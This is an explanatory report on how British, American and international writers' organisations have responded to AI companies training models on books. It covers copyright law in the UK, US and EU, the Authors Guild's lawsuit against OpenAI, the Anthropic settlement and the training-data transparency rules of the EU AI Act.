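# The Society of Authors, the Authors Guild and international writers' bodies on AI

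## The writers' organisations and the copyright laws they work under

The Society of Authors is the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. It was founded in 1884 to advise individual authors and to lobby on copyright and contracts. Since 2023 much of that lobbying has concerned generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Companies that build this software have copied enormous numbers of books, mostly without asking. Writers' organisations in many countries have responded with a shared demand for consent, credit and compensation, meaning that a company should ask authors before it uses their work, name them and pay them. The Society presses this demand in London, and also through American, European and international bodies because much of the copying happens outside the reach of British law.

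### Four organisations

The Society of Authors had 12,500 members in 2026, and is both a registered company and an independent trade union. Members' subscriptions bring in 65 to 70 per cent of its income, according to Giles (2023), in *The Translators Association*. The rest comes from investments, donations and grants, fees for managing charitable foundations, and royalties and commission from the literary estates it looks after. Its staff check members' contracts clause by clause, which matters most to people without agents, including most literary translators. The Society can also lobby ministers and sign letters, but it cannot simply sue on its members' behalf, because the right to sue over a book generally belongs to the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee.

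The Authors Guild (the Guild) is the largest professional organisation for writers in the United States, with more than 13,000 members in 2023. Its members pay dues, and a sister foundation raises donations. The Guild offers much the same help as the Society, including contract reviews, copyright advice and intervention in disputes, but it goes to court more readily. It sued Google in 2005 over the scanning of millions of library books, and lost on appeal ten years later. In a related case against HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, the federal appeals court in New York held in 2014 that the Guild could not sue over its members' copyrights. So when the Guild sued the AI company OpenAI in 2023, it did so alongside novelists who own their copyrights.

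The European Writers' Council (EWC) is a federation of writers' organisations, not individual writers. The EWC's *Who We Are* gives its membership as 55 associations in 34 countries, with over 260,000 authors between them. Such figures are the combined memberships of national bodies, not counts of writers who support a particular position on AI. The EWC lobbies the European Parliament and the European Commission, and has observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for copyright and patents.

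The International Authors Forum (IAF) works on the same principle worldwide and also includes visual artists. It launched at WIPO in December 2013 (Jewell, 2014). According to a later joint statement with library and publishing bodies, it had over 85 member organisations representing more than 750,000 creators (IFLA, *International organisations for authors, publishers, booksellers and libraries call for key freedoms*). Ten more joined in 2026 (Barone, *IAF welcomes ten new members from across the globe*).

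The IAF is a modest operation. Its treasurer reported a small loss and asked members for donations at the general meeting in May 2021, according to the International Authors Forum's *IAF AGM 2021 Draft minutes for approval* (2022). The treasurer came from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, a UK body that collects fees for uses such as photocopying and passes them on to writers. Collecting societies also supported the EWC's annual assembly in June 2026, according to the European Writers' Council's *EWC AGM 2026* (2026). Such societies stand to gain if AI companies start paying for licences, which is relevant when either federation recommends licensing, though it does not make the recommendation wrong.

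The same 2021 meeting gives a fair idea of what the IAF is for. Mary Rasenberger of the Guild explained how American authors had won a small-claims system for copyright disputes. Nicola Solomon, then the Society's chief executive, urged the other members to lobby for similar courts in their own countries.

### Who belongs to what

The Society belongs to both federations, though the starting dates are uncertain. The European Writers' Council (EWC) lists the Society in *Our Members* without a joining date. The earliest firm evidence is from 13 October 2021, when the EWC's *Forced liquidation*, a protest against the closure of the Belarusian writers' union, quoted the Society as an "EWC Member". Four months earlier, in *The digital future*, the EWC had described its reach by naming several countries outside the EU, but not the UK. That hints that the Society joined between June and October 2021,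 but the description may have been incomplete, and the Society may also have been a member at some earlier time.

In June 2022 Ambre Morvan, who advises on contracts and public policy at the Society, represented the Society at the EWC's assembly in Madrid and spoke about how authors can earn a living, according to the European Writers' Council's *The EWC Annual General Assembly was succesfully held in Madrid* (2022). Morvan now works with the EWC's task force on copyright and contracts.

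The International Authors Forum (IAF) lists both the Society and the Guild in *Our Members*, again without dates. Solomon was seconding motions at the IAF by May 2021, so the Society had joined by then. Solomon and Rasenberger joined the IAF's steering committee in March 2022, according to its *Announcement of elections 2022* (2022). Solomon's successor, Anna Ganley, has also served on the IAF's board, according to a speaker's biography from the writers' organisation New Writing South.

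The Translators Association, a specialist group inside the Society with some 850 members in 2023, belongs to CEATL, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations. Giles specifies that the group, not the Society as a whole, is the member. CEATL's *Who we are* describes a federation of 38 associations in 30 countries, representing about 10,000 translators. CEATL is itself a member of the IAF, so the Society's translators are represented there in two ways.

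The Guild is American, so it is outside the European federations. It has a non-binding agreement with the EWC to work together on authors' rights. The European Writers' Council (2023) announced the agreement that July and gave the public release of generative AI as one reason for it.

### How a book becomes training material

A large language model is a program that continues text. To build one, a company gathers a vast collection of writing, removes duplicates and stray formatting, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a run of tokens from a book and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. At first these probabilities are close to random. The training software compares them with the token that follows in the book, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more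 probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent prose. Companies value books as training data because they are long, professionally edited, and sustain a plot or an argument over hundreds of pages.

Copyright is mainly a right to control copying, and training a model on a novel requires copying it. The company has to copy a file of the novel onto its servers and process it in several stages. That file has often come from a shadow library, a website that offers pirated books for free. It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. Its parameters are numbers that don't contain the novel's text in readable form, yet models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially from works that occur many times in the training data.

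In *Great exploitations*, Ganley complains about the piracy and the training, and adds that models generate derivative works "in the style of" the originals. Authors have the weakest legal case on that last point, because copyright protects a book's words and detailed invention but lets anyone imitate its style.

### Fair use and class actions in the United States

American law permits some unlicensed copying under a defence called fair use, which judges apply case by case. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work; the nature of the work, with fiction better protected than fact; how much the user copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

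Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to books and language models in June 2025 but reasoned differently. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it offered too little evidence that it had harmed the market for their books. He added that training on books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

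The Society and the Creators' Rights Alliance, a UK coalition of creators' bodies, wrote to more than 70 technology companies asking them to train their systems ethically. Ganley reports that few replied, and that those that did said they needed no licence because of fair use, an American doctrine. Ganley answers that fair use and its UK counterpart, fair dealing, cover only a handful of specific, non-commercial cases. This is mistaken about American law, since Google, a commercial company, won on fair use against the Guild, but it is closer to accurate for UK law.

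In the United States, class-action procedure matters as much as copyright doctrine. A few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, and once a judge approves the class, the result binds every member who does not opt out. Without class actions, hardly any novelist could afford to sue an AI company. After Alsup approved a class of people with rights in the pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. Some belong to British writers, and in September 2026 the Society of Authors was advising members who had received settlement notices.

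### The European opt-out

EU law has a list of copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. The relevant exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial companies, copy it for this purpose unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Rightsholders cannot opt out of a second exception, which covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

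Writers' bodies object to the opt-out for two reasons. Thirteen federations, including the EWC and CEATL, argued in CIAM's *Joint Statement on AI and Draft AI Act* (2023) that it cannot work unless developers disclose what they copy, since authors cannot enforce a reservation if they never learn that someone has broken it. They also pointed out that lawmakers had originally allowed mining for research and the study of trends. The IAF's objection is more fundamental. In *IAF’s principles for Artificial Intelligence and Authorship*, Barone says that any exploitation of a work, "however transient", requires permission and payment. On that view, even a better opt-out would be the wrong rule, because authors would still have to ask to be excluded.

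### The United Kingdom

UK law, as written, is stricter. Fair dealing applies only to purposes the statute names, such as criticism, news reporting and private study. The exception for text and data mining, in force since 2014, covers non-commercial research only. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs a licence.

In December 2024 the government proposed to change this. Its consultation favoured a European-style exception that would let companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the rightsholder had opted out, together with new transparency duties. Only about 3 per cent of those who responded through the online form chose that option, while a large majority wanted licences in every case. In 2025 the House of Lords tried several times to add disclosure duties to a data bill, but the government had the Commons remove them and promised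 only to report on the subject. In that report, published in March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option without choosing another. As of late 2026, the law on copying has not changed.

Ganley, of the Society of Authors, calls the UK copyright framework a "gold standard" that needs no changes, but asks for separate rules to make AI companies disclose the specific works they train on. Such rules would complement the existing law, because a strong right is of little use to an author who cannot find out whether anyone has infringed it.

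### One novel in three systems

Suppose a London publisher releases a book by a novelist in Leeds. An American company downloads a pirated copy to a server in California, trains a model on it, and sells access to the model in Paris, Berlin and London.

The copying happened in the United States, so American law governs it. An international treaty, the Berne Convention, entitles the novelist to the same protection there as an American, but that protection is subject to fair use. Few British authors would know the registration rules unless somebody told them. If the book first appeared only in Britain, its author can sue without registering it in the United States. But without timely registration, the author cannot claim statutory damages, the fixed sums of up to $150,000 a work that make defendants fear American lawsuits, and may also be excluded from a class action.

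European law looks more promising, since a pirated file hardly counts as lawful access. But Article 4 deals with copying inside the EU, and none took place there. The separate EU AI Act does call on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to respect opt-outs wherever they trained the models. That helps only if the novelist or the publisher opted out in time and the company noticed. A Munich court provided another possible argument in November 2025, when it held that song lyrics a model had memorised amounted to copies inside the model. A novel that appears only once or twice in the training data is less likely to be memorised.

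The UK, the novelist's own country, may offer the least legal recourse. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued the AI company Stability AI in London but had to drop its main claim, about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store the pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. Earlier in the case, the court had refused to let one claimant sue on behalf of some 50,000 other rightsholders. England has no general equivalent of the American class action, and a union cannot create one.

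So the strict British rule against commercial copying, which the Society has worked to keep, does little for this book. Any compensation for the copying would most likely come from an American court, where the Guild has the experience. The EU sets the rules on what a company must disclose before it sells a model there. The UK has had no vote on those rules since 2020, but the EWC lobbies in Brussels. At home, the Society can seek a law requiring companies to disclose their training material if they want to sell in Britain, which companies would accept more easily if other countries required the same.

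### Four kinds of tie

The Society commits itself much more when it signs a letter than when it endorses another body's work. It took responsibility for the text of the letter to the technology companies by signing it. Its endorsement of the Guild's campaign against OpenAI gave the campaign public support without making the Society a signatory or a party to a lawsuit.

The Society is less directly involved when it acts through a federation. The EWC and CEATL signed the September 2023 statement on the AI Act. The Society did not, although it belongs to one of them and its translators' group belongs to the other. Such a statement is good evidence of what the federations wanted, but only indirect evidence of what the Society wanted.

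A joint scheme ties writers' organisations together most closely, because the partners share a set of rules and each has to make them work for its own members. One example is the Human Authored label, which authors use to declare that a person wrote a book's text. The Guild started the scheme, and the Society adopted it for the UK.

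## The Society and the Authors Guild's campaign against OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

The first American lawsuit over AI training that the Society is known to have supported was brought by the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, not by the Guild. In the summer of 2023 they sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in San Francisco on behalf of a broad class of copyright owners. They argued that ChatGPT could summarise their novels only because OpenAI had trained it on them. Nicola Solomon, then the Society's chief executive, welcomed the suit in early July. According to Books+Publishing's *UK Society of Authors welcomes legal action against OpenAI*, Solomon wanted companies to ask authors before using their work and to publish the sources of their training data.

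The summaries were weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the books. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, told The Guardian (2023) that ChatGPT might work just as well without the books themselves, because people discuss novels all over the internet. Authors now have better evidence, because OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a court brief of September 2026 that it trained its models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library.

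### The Guild's open letter

On 18 July 2023 the Guild released an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. Its press release (Authors Guild, 2023) lists three demands: that companies obtain permission to use copyrighted material in generative AI, pay writers fairly for past and ongoing use, and pay writers when AI output draws on their work, whether or not that output infringes current law.

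The demand about output went well beyond existing law, so the Guild would have to win such payments through negotiation or legislation rather than in court. The Guild proposed a collective licence, under which a single body would bargain with AI companies for authors and share out the fees. The licence would cover past uses automatically, but future uses only if the author opted in.

Nearly 8,000 people had signed by 20 July, according to the Guardian. The Star's *Over 9,000 authors say AI firms exploit books as 'food' for chatbots* (2023) reported that the count passed 9,000 within days. It had passed 15,000 by the end of September. The Guild's figure includes "supporters" as well as writers. Philip Pullman, a former president of the Society, was among the British signatories.

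Solomon told the Guardian that the Society's staff "fully support" the letter, but called influencing developers "only one part of the challenge". The Society had discussed its own open letter but had no firm plans for one. It was concentrating on lobbying the British government.

### Authors Guild v. OpenAI

On 19 September 2023 the Guild and 17 novelists, including George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Manhattan. They asked to represent a class of fiction writers whose books OpenAI had used for training. According to The Bookseller, Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, said that novelists formed a well-defined class and that people were already using OpenAI's models to mimic their books. The Guild soon helped nonfiction writers start a parallel case. In December the plaintiffs added Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer at the time, as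 a defendant.

The plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had copied the novels without asking or paying, when it could have used out-of-copyright books or bought licences. They alleged that this harmed authors financially and reduced their control over their work. Somebody had used OpenAI's software to write the two missing volumes of Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and companies were selling prompts that let users "enter the world" of an author's books. Such examples make a stronger legal case than complaints about style, because they involve an author's own characters and plots. OpenAI responded that it respected authors' rights and was already in talks with creators, including the Guild.

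The Guild had tried to negotiate before it sued. Its president, Maya Shanbhag Lang, told members that its lawyers had discussed licences with AI companies and that the Guild was not against AI. Lang (2023) also mentioned meetings with "partner organizations" but did not name them.

The Society was not a plaintiff. There is no known statement by the Society about this suit, or record of the two bodies working on it together. The Society's documented support covers the open letter and the Tremblay and Awad suit. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the Society wanted the Guild to win.

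### The Society's own letter, August 2024

At an extraordinary general meeting on 2 May 2024, the Society's members voted for a resolution stating that they did not consent to AI developers using their work. In August the Society sent its own letter to companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta. The letter overlaps with the Guild's on permission and payment, but the Society asked for more in other respects.

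| | The Guild, July 2023 | The Society, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Obtain it for use in generative AI | Obtain it before any use, after a detailed request |
| Payment for use | Past and ongoing | Past and future |
| Payment for output | Yes, even if the output is lawful | No separate demand, but the Society says output that reproduces a substantial part of a work is infringement |
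| Credit | In the press release, but not one of the three demands | Name the author in all cases |
| Disclosure | Not one of the three demands | Identify the works used so far |
| Removal | Not one of the three demands | Remove unlicensed works on request and provide evidence |
| Time limit | None given | 7 days to acknowledge, 21 days for a substantive reply |

The Guild had made a public appeal with famous names attached, but the Society's letter reads more like a solicitor's warning. In it, the Society put the companies on "express notice" that its members had not given permission, and asserted that unlicensed use was "plainly against UK law". The demand for disclosure also reflects British authors' greater difficulty in obtaining companies' records. An American court can order a company to hand them over once a lawsuit is under way, whereas few British authors could get a case that far.

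Two law firms, Lewis Silkin and Wiggin, suggested that the letter might also serve as an opt-out under the EU's copyright directive. That is doubtful for books online, because software that collects web pages cannot read a letter held by a company's legal department.

The Society's members had already given notice through the Creators' Rights Alliance, to which the Society belongs. On 7 August the Alliance sent its own letter, *Protected Works* (2024), on behalf of more than 500,000 creators. It also asked companies to accept that some creators would refuse on ethical or economic grounds, whatever the price. The few companies that answered relied on American fair use, so British authors had a considerable stake in how American judges ruled on that defence.

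### The fair use rulings and the motions of 2026

William Alsup's finding in San Francisco in June 2025 that training was fair use applies only to the three writers who sued Anthropic, because he approved a class only for the piracy claims. Vince Chhabria's ruling for Meta, also in San Francisco that month, likewise covered only the writers who sued.

The judges also disagreed about market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-written books harms authors even if none of those books copies theirs. Alsup thought this was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce countless competing books very quickly. Authors badly need the theory because they have much less harm to show if only direct copying in the output counts.

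Neither ruling binds Sidney Stein, the New York judge in the Guild's case. Since April 2025, Stein has handled the case together with other suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including one by *The New York Times*. Later that year, Stein allowed the authors to pursue their claim that ChatGPT's summaries infringed their copyrights, according to MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI*.

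On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. The authors want Stein to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights by downloading pirated books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. According to the Authors Guild (2026), they also cite a "torrent" of AI-generated books as evidence of dilution. One of their exhibits shows that OpenAI's head of model writing quality had described a "research mission" to have the company's models write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series.

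OpenAI argues that training extracts statistical patterns of language, which nobody owns, and serves a purpose quite different from that of a novel. It says that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs, or about seven in ten million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. The figure is good evidence against the charge that ChatGPT gives out free copies, but it has no bearing on dilution or on how OpenAI got the books. On dilution, OpenAI argues that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new, non-infringing works, and that the plaintiffs' books still sell.

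The downloads are OpenAI's most awkward problem, because Alsup treated Anthropic's building of a pirated library as a separate act that fair use did not excuse. OpenAI argues that its downloading was part of a single transformative use, one that gives the material a new purpose. The outcome may depend largely on whether Stein judges the download and the training together or separately. Microsoft makes a similar argument about OpenAI's downloads and adds that it downloaded nothing itself, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026).

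The US government has sided with OpenAI. In a filing about the newspaper case, the United States (2026) warned that a misunderstanding of fair use could hold back scientific progress, and said its legal arguments apply to book authors too. It wants courts to assess training separately from what a model later produces, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Stein does not have to agree, and outside groups and individuals filed 52 further briefs in October, most of them supporting the copyright owners, according to Harfield (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for those owners. It is unclear whether the Society or either of its federations backed one.

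The two sides finished their written arguments in November 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Authors Guild says it expects a decision in early 2027, though Stein could send some questions to a jury. Stein will consider whether to approve a class only after ruling on the merits. For now the case covers only the claims of the Guild and 13 named authors, none of them British, and Tremblay and Awad are no longer among them. A victory would set a helpful precedent for British authors but would not in itself pay them anything.

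### What the Anthropic settlement pays

Payments have begun in the case against Anthropic. The Guild was not a plaintiff, but it advised the authors' lawyers on the claim form and on how to divide the money. A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, and the administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November.

The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70 per cent of the full payment, which implies a total of roughly $3,150. By default, a trade book's author and publisher split this equally. A British novelist with one eligible book still under contract would receive about $1,100 at first and about $1,570 in all. An author who has recovered the rights keeps the whole amount.

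Publishers with many titles in the settlement can receive large sums. Strauss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Settlement Update* that the British publisher Bloomsbury counted 14,087 of its titles in the settlement and expected $21 million as its half. The books' authors should share about the same amount.

Some writers considered the payment too low. Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic and five other AI companies separately, arguing that $3,000 is only 2 per cent of the $150,000 a court can award for wilful infringement (Publishers Weekly). The judge who approved the settlement noted that the payment is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, and a trial could have left authors with nothing, as the Guild reports in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

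The settlement partly meets the Society's demands of 2024. It provides payment for past copying and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to its legal duties to preserve evidence. It also produced a searchable list of works, which is close to the disclosure the Society had requested. *Transatlantic Comments on the Anthropic AI Settlement* (Anderson, 2025) reports that Dan Conway of the UK's Publishers Association said the data behind the settlement proved that detailed transparency was technically possible. But Anthropic did not agree to ask permission in future or to credit anyone. The money is also not a fee for training its products. Anthropic maintains that it did not use either pirated collection to train any model it has released commercially.

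### The registration condition

A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and was registered with the US Copyright Office by a set deadline. It had to be registered within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it, with 10 August 2022 as the latest date. The author's nationality was irrelevant, but the rule was likely to disadvantage British writers because copyright in the UK arises automatically and there is no official register. A book with an American edition had a better chance if the publisher registered it.

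Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reports that roughly 3 million were duplicates and 2.5 million were works in other languages, mostly without US registration. About a third of the remaining 1.5 million works, all in English, reached the final list. Many of the others had been registered late or not at all.

Writers whose books were excluded keep their right to sue, but most would have to prove their actual losses, and the damages for a single novel would seldom cover an American lawyer's fees. A few may recover the money from their publishers instead. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors whose books it failed to register, and the Guild has urged other publishers to do the same.

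### The Society's advice to its members

When the settlement received preliminary approval in September 2025, Ganley called it "a win for authors and rights holders" and promised to examine what it meant for people in the UK. Conway was more specific, calling it a clear win for those "with copyright registered in the United States".

A year later the Society's staff were helping members with the paperwork. The administrator had sent every claimant a summary of who else had claimed each book and what share they wanted. Some publishers had claimed the full payment by mistake, or had claimed books whose rights had gone back to the author. Davis (2026), in *Anthropic settlement notices*, tells members to check every detail and, in a dispute, to follow the Guild's "excellent guidance". This is the clearest documented case of the Society drawing on the Guild's legal work for its own members. Davis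 also warns that a publisher may have a valid claim unless the rights reverted before 10 August 2022, and that no money will arrive until the claimants resolve their dispute. The notices gave them 30 days, which the administrator later extended to 60.

British claimants also had a problem with tax. According to *Trouble with the Anthropic 'AI' claim?* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, they could not complete the online form without an American tax or social security number. The Society advised them to file Form W-8BEN, which certifies that the claimant does not live in the United States, using a UK tax number and signing in ink.

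## European and international demands for transparency, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft was mainly a product-safety law, with strict rules for uses such as recruitment and policing, and it didn't mention the books that companies copy to train their models. The EWC and its allies spent the next three years lobbying for rules on this copying, and partly succeeded.

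Six of the EWC's joint statements on the Act, from February 2023 to July 2025, have full signature lists, and the Society does not appear on any of them. Nearly all the signatories are European and international federations rather than national unions, so the Society's absence does not suggest disagreement.

### From deepfakes to training data

The first statement, the European Writers' Council's *Joint statement from authors' and performers' organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (9 February 2023), was mostly about AI output. The Commission's draft required people who used AI to generate or manipulate images, sound or video to disclose it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted an exception for "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional" work. Six federations, representing writers, composers, directors, screenwriters, actors and musicians, objected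 to the exception in the statement. They saw no need for secrecy and feared that the exception would weaken creators' right to credit. They also complained about training without consent, but the draft had no clause on training data.

In June 2023, the European Parliament added a requirement to the draft AI Act that developers of generative AI publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. On 26 September, 13 federations, including the European Writers' Council (EWC) and the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL), asked the negotiators for "absolute transparency" about both training material and output (EWC, *13 International and European Authors' and Performers' federations*, 2023).

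In October the EWC joined the European federations of publishers and booksellers to complain about pirated books. Akin's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) reports that the three bodies accused developers of illegally using millions of books and warned that the resulting models could mass-produce misleading content. Authors and publishers both need to know what a company copied, though they often disagree about who should control AI rights and how to divide the money.

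By November 2023, France, Germany and Italy were proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Thirteen federations responded on 23 November with the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They wanted companies to keep records of their training data, prove that they had trained lawfully, and put visible or audible labels on AI output. They also urged lawmakers not to mention Article 4 of the copyright directive, the exception that allows text and data mining unless rightsholders opt out, because nobody had yet shown that it worked. A mention would also weaken the argument that the exception did not cover generative AI at all.

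The negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding rules and extended the public summary to all training content. But the deal also referred to Article 4 and did not require companies to prove that their training was lawful.

### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

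Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should also protect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". Authors and AI companies could both find support in that passage, and they have argued about it ever since.

The labelling duties are narrower than the federations wanted. Providers must put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, sound and video, and chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, but in an evidently artistic or fictional work they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. So the exception the federations had opposed in February 2023 survived in a weaker form. Text needs a visible label only if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a publisher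 can sell an AI-written novel in the EU without telling readers. Even public-interest text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

In April 2024, shortly before the Act became law, 13 organisations welcomed it as a first step but called it a "temporary fix". Their main worry, set out in the European Writers' Council's *Joint Statement on Generative Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* (2024), was still the copyright exception in Article 4. They argued that lawmakers had written the exception without large generative models in mind, and that the Act did not extend it to such models. They also doubted that an extension could pass the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its author. But if the exception does not cover generative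 models, it is hard to see why the Act requires the companies that develop them to respect opt-outs from it.

The organisations pointed out that authors usually transfer rights to publishers under agreements that predate generative AI, so a publisher may be able to decide whether to opt out. They wanted authors to have a say in that decision.

### The code of practice and the template

The Act left much of the detail to two later documents, the compulsory template for the summary and a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying.

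While officials and outside experts were drafting both, 13 organisations wrote to the European commissioners responsible for technology (Henna Virkkunen) and culture (Glenn Micallef). Their letter, the European Writers' Council's *The Impact of AI on the European creative communities* (2024), reported that none of their members had managed to opt out effectively in the five years since the directive. The organisations accepted trade secrecy only for material a company had acquired legally: "A recipe may remain secret but that does not justify stealing the ingredients."

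The third draft of the code, in March 2025, drew objections from a wider coalition that included publishers, film producers, record companies and journalists. Meyer (2025), in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*, quotes their view that "no code would be better" than this draft. The only opt-out method that the draft treated as binding was robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator asks automated crawlers to stay away. This method is little help to novelists, who do not run the sites where pirated copies of their books appear. The draft also required only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites, and no longer made companies disclose how they handled opt-outs. In reply, the Commission called the code a compromise and said it would judge the final version. Meyer names only some of the signatories, and neither the EWC nor the Society is among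 those named.

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025 and the template two weeks later. Signing the code remained optional, but Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had warned non-signatories to expect more scrutiny.

### Looking for one novel in a summary

Whether a novelist can find out if a company trained a model on a particular book depends on where the company got the book. The table is based on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

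| Source of the novel | What the company must publish | What the novelist can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Free public dataset | Its name and a link, if it exceeds 3 per cent of the public datasets used for that type of content; otherwise a general description | Possibly the answer, if the dataset has a name and is searchable |
| Licence from a publisher | Whether it has any licences, and for what type of content | Nothing about which publisher or book |
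| Another organisation's private dataset | Its name, but only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Usually nothing about individual books |
| The company's own web crawling | Crawlers used, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by volume | Which large sites it copied, but not which pages |
| Other sources, such as print books it scanned | A description in its own words | Perhaps that it scanned books |

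The first row offers the best chance. For example, anyone with a copy of Books3, a well-known collection of some 190,000 pirated books, can search it for a title. But Books3 contains only about 100 gigabytes of text, so a company that used more than about 3.3 terabytes of public text datasets would not have to name it.

The Commission asks for little information about licensed material because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know what they cover. This is reasonable for a publisher that negotiated a licence, but less reasonable for an author whose publisher agreed to one without explaining it.

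Pirated books could be even harder to find. In *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, the Danish anti-piracy group Rettighedsalliancen fears that companies will report downloads from LibGen under "other sources", since they did not use a crawler to get them. A vague sentence might then be enough to comply. Companies must also describe how they remove illegal content from their training data, but only in general terms.

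The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they copied material from a website that is not on the list of domains. The recommendation covers only sites where the rightsholders themselves made their work available, which excludes pirate sites. The AI Office checks whether a company has completed the summary properly, but it will not investigate individual books, and it leaves disputes over particular works to mediators and national courts. A court can order a company to provide information, but a novelist would first need enough evidence to bring a case, which the summary was supposed to make easier.

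### Why 40 organisations called it a betrayal

On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations, including the European Writers' Council (EWC) and CEATL but not the IAF, rejected the code, the template and the accompanying guidelines. They argued in the EWC's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives* (2025) that the Commission had largely ignored copyright holders, whose rights lawmakers had designed these rules to help enforce. They also said the template would not provide enough transparency about most of the works used, but did not list its individual faults.

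The Commission mainly argued that the Act calls for a summary, and that a list of individual works would go beyond that. It also wanted to protect commercially sensitive information about how companies choose and combine their data, and to spare small developers unnecessary work. The Commission is probably right about the wording. But the organisations have the better argument about the summary's purpose, because a summary that rarely tells authors whether a company used their books does little to help them enforce their rights.

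AI companies complained that the rules were too burdensome. Google signed the code but warned that exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. A list of copied books would also be useful evidence for anyone suing the companies, which is a motive they are less likely to mention.

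Some campaigners for open access to culture wanted AI companies to disclose more about their training data, but not to list every item. Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind widely used free licences, and Communia, a European association that defends the public domain, put this case to the negotiators in October 2023. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) supports disclosing information about all training data, not only copyrighted works, with lighter duties for small and non-commercial developers. The two groups feared that without these lighter duties, only a few rich companies could afford to build AI. They thought a full list would be impractical, and unnecessary for checking whether companies respected opt-outs.

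The template is much closer to this position than to the EWC's. The practical objection is convincing for web pages, because there are billions of them and most have no record of who owns the copyright. Books are much easier to identify because they have titles, named authors and usually ISBNs, and the Anthropic settlement has already produced a searchable list. The Commission could have asked for a list of books and a summary of everything else, which would have met most of the novelist's needs without requiring an inventory of the web.

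### What applies in December 2026

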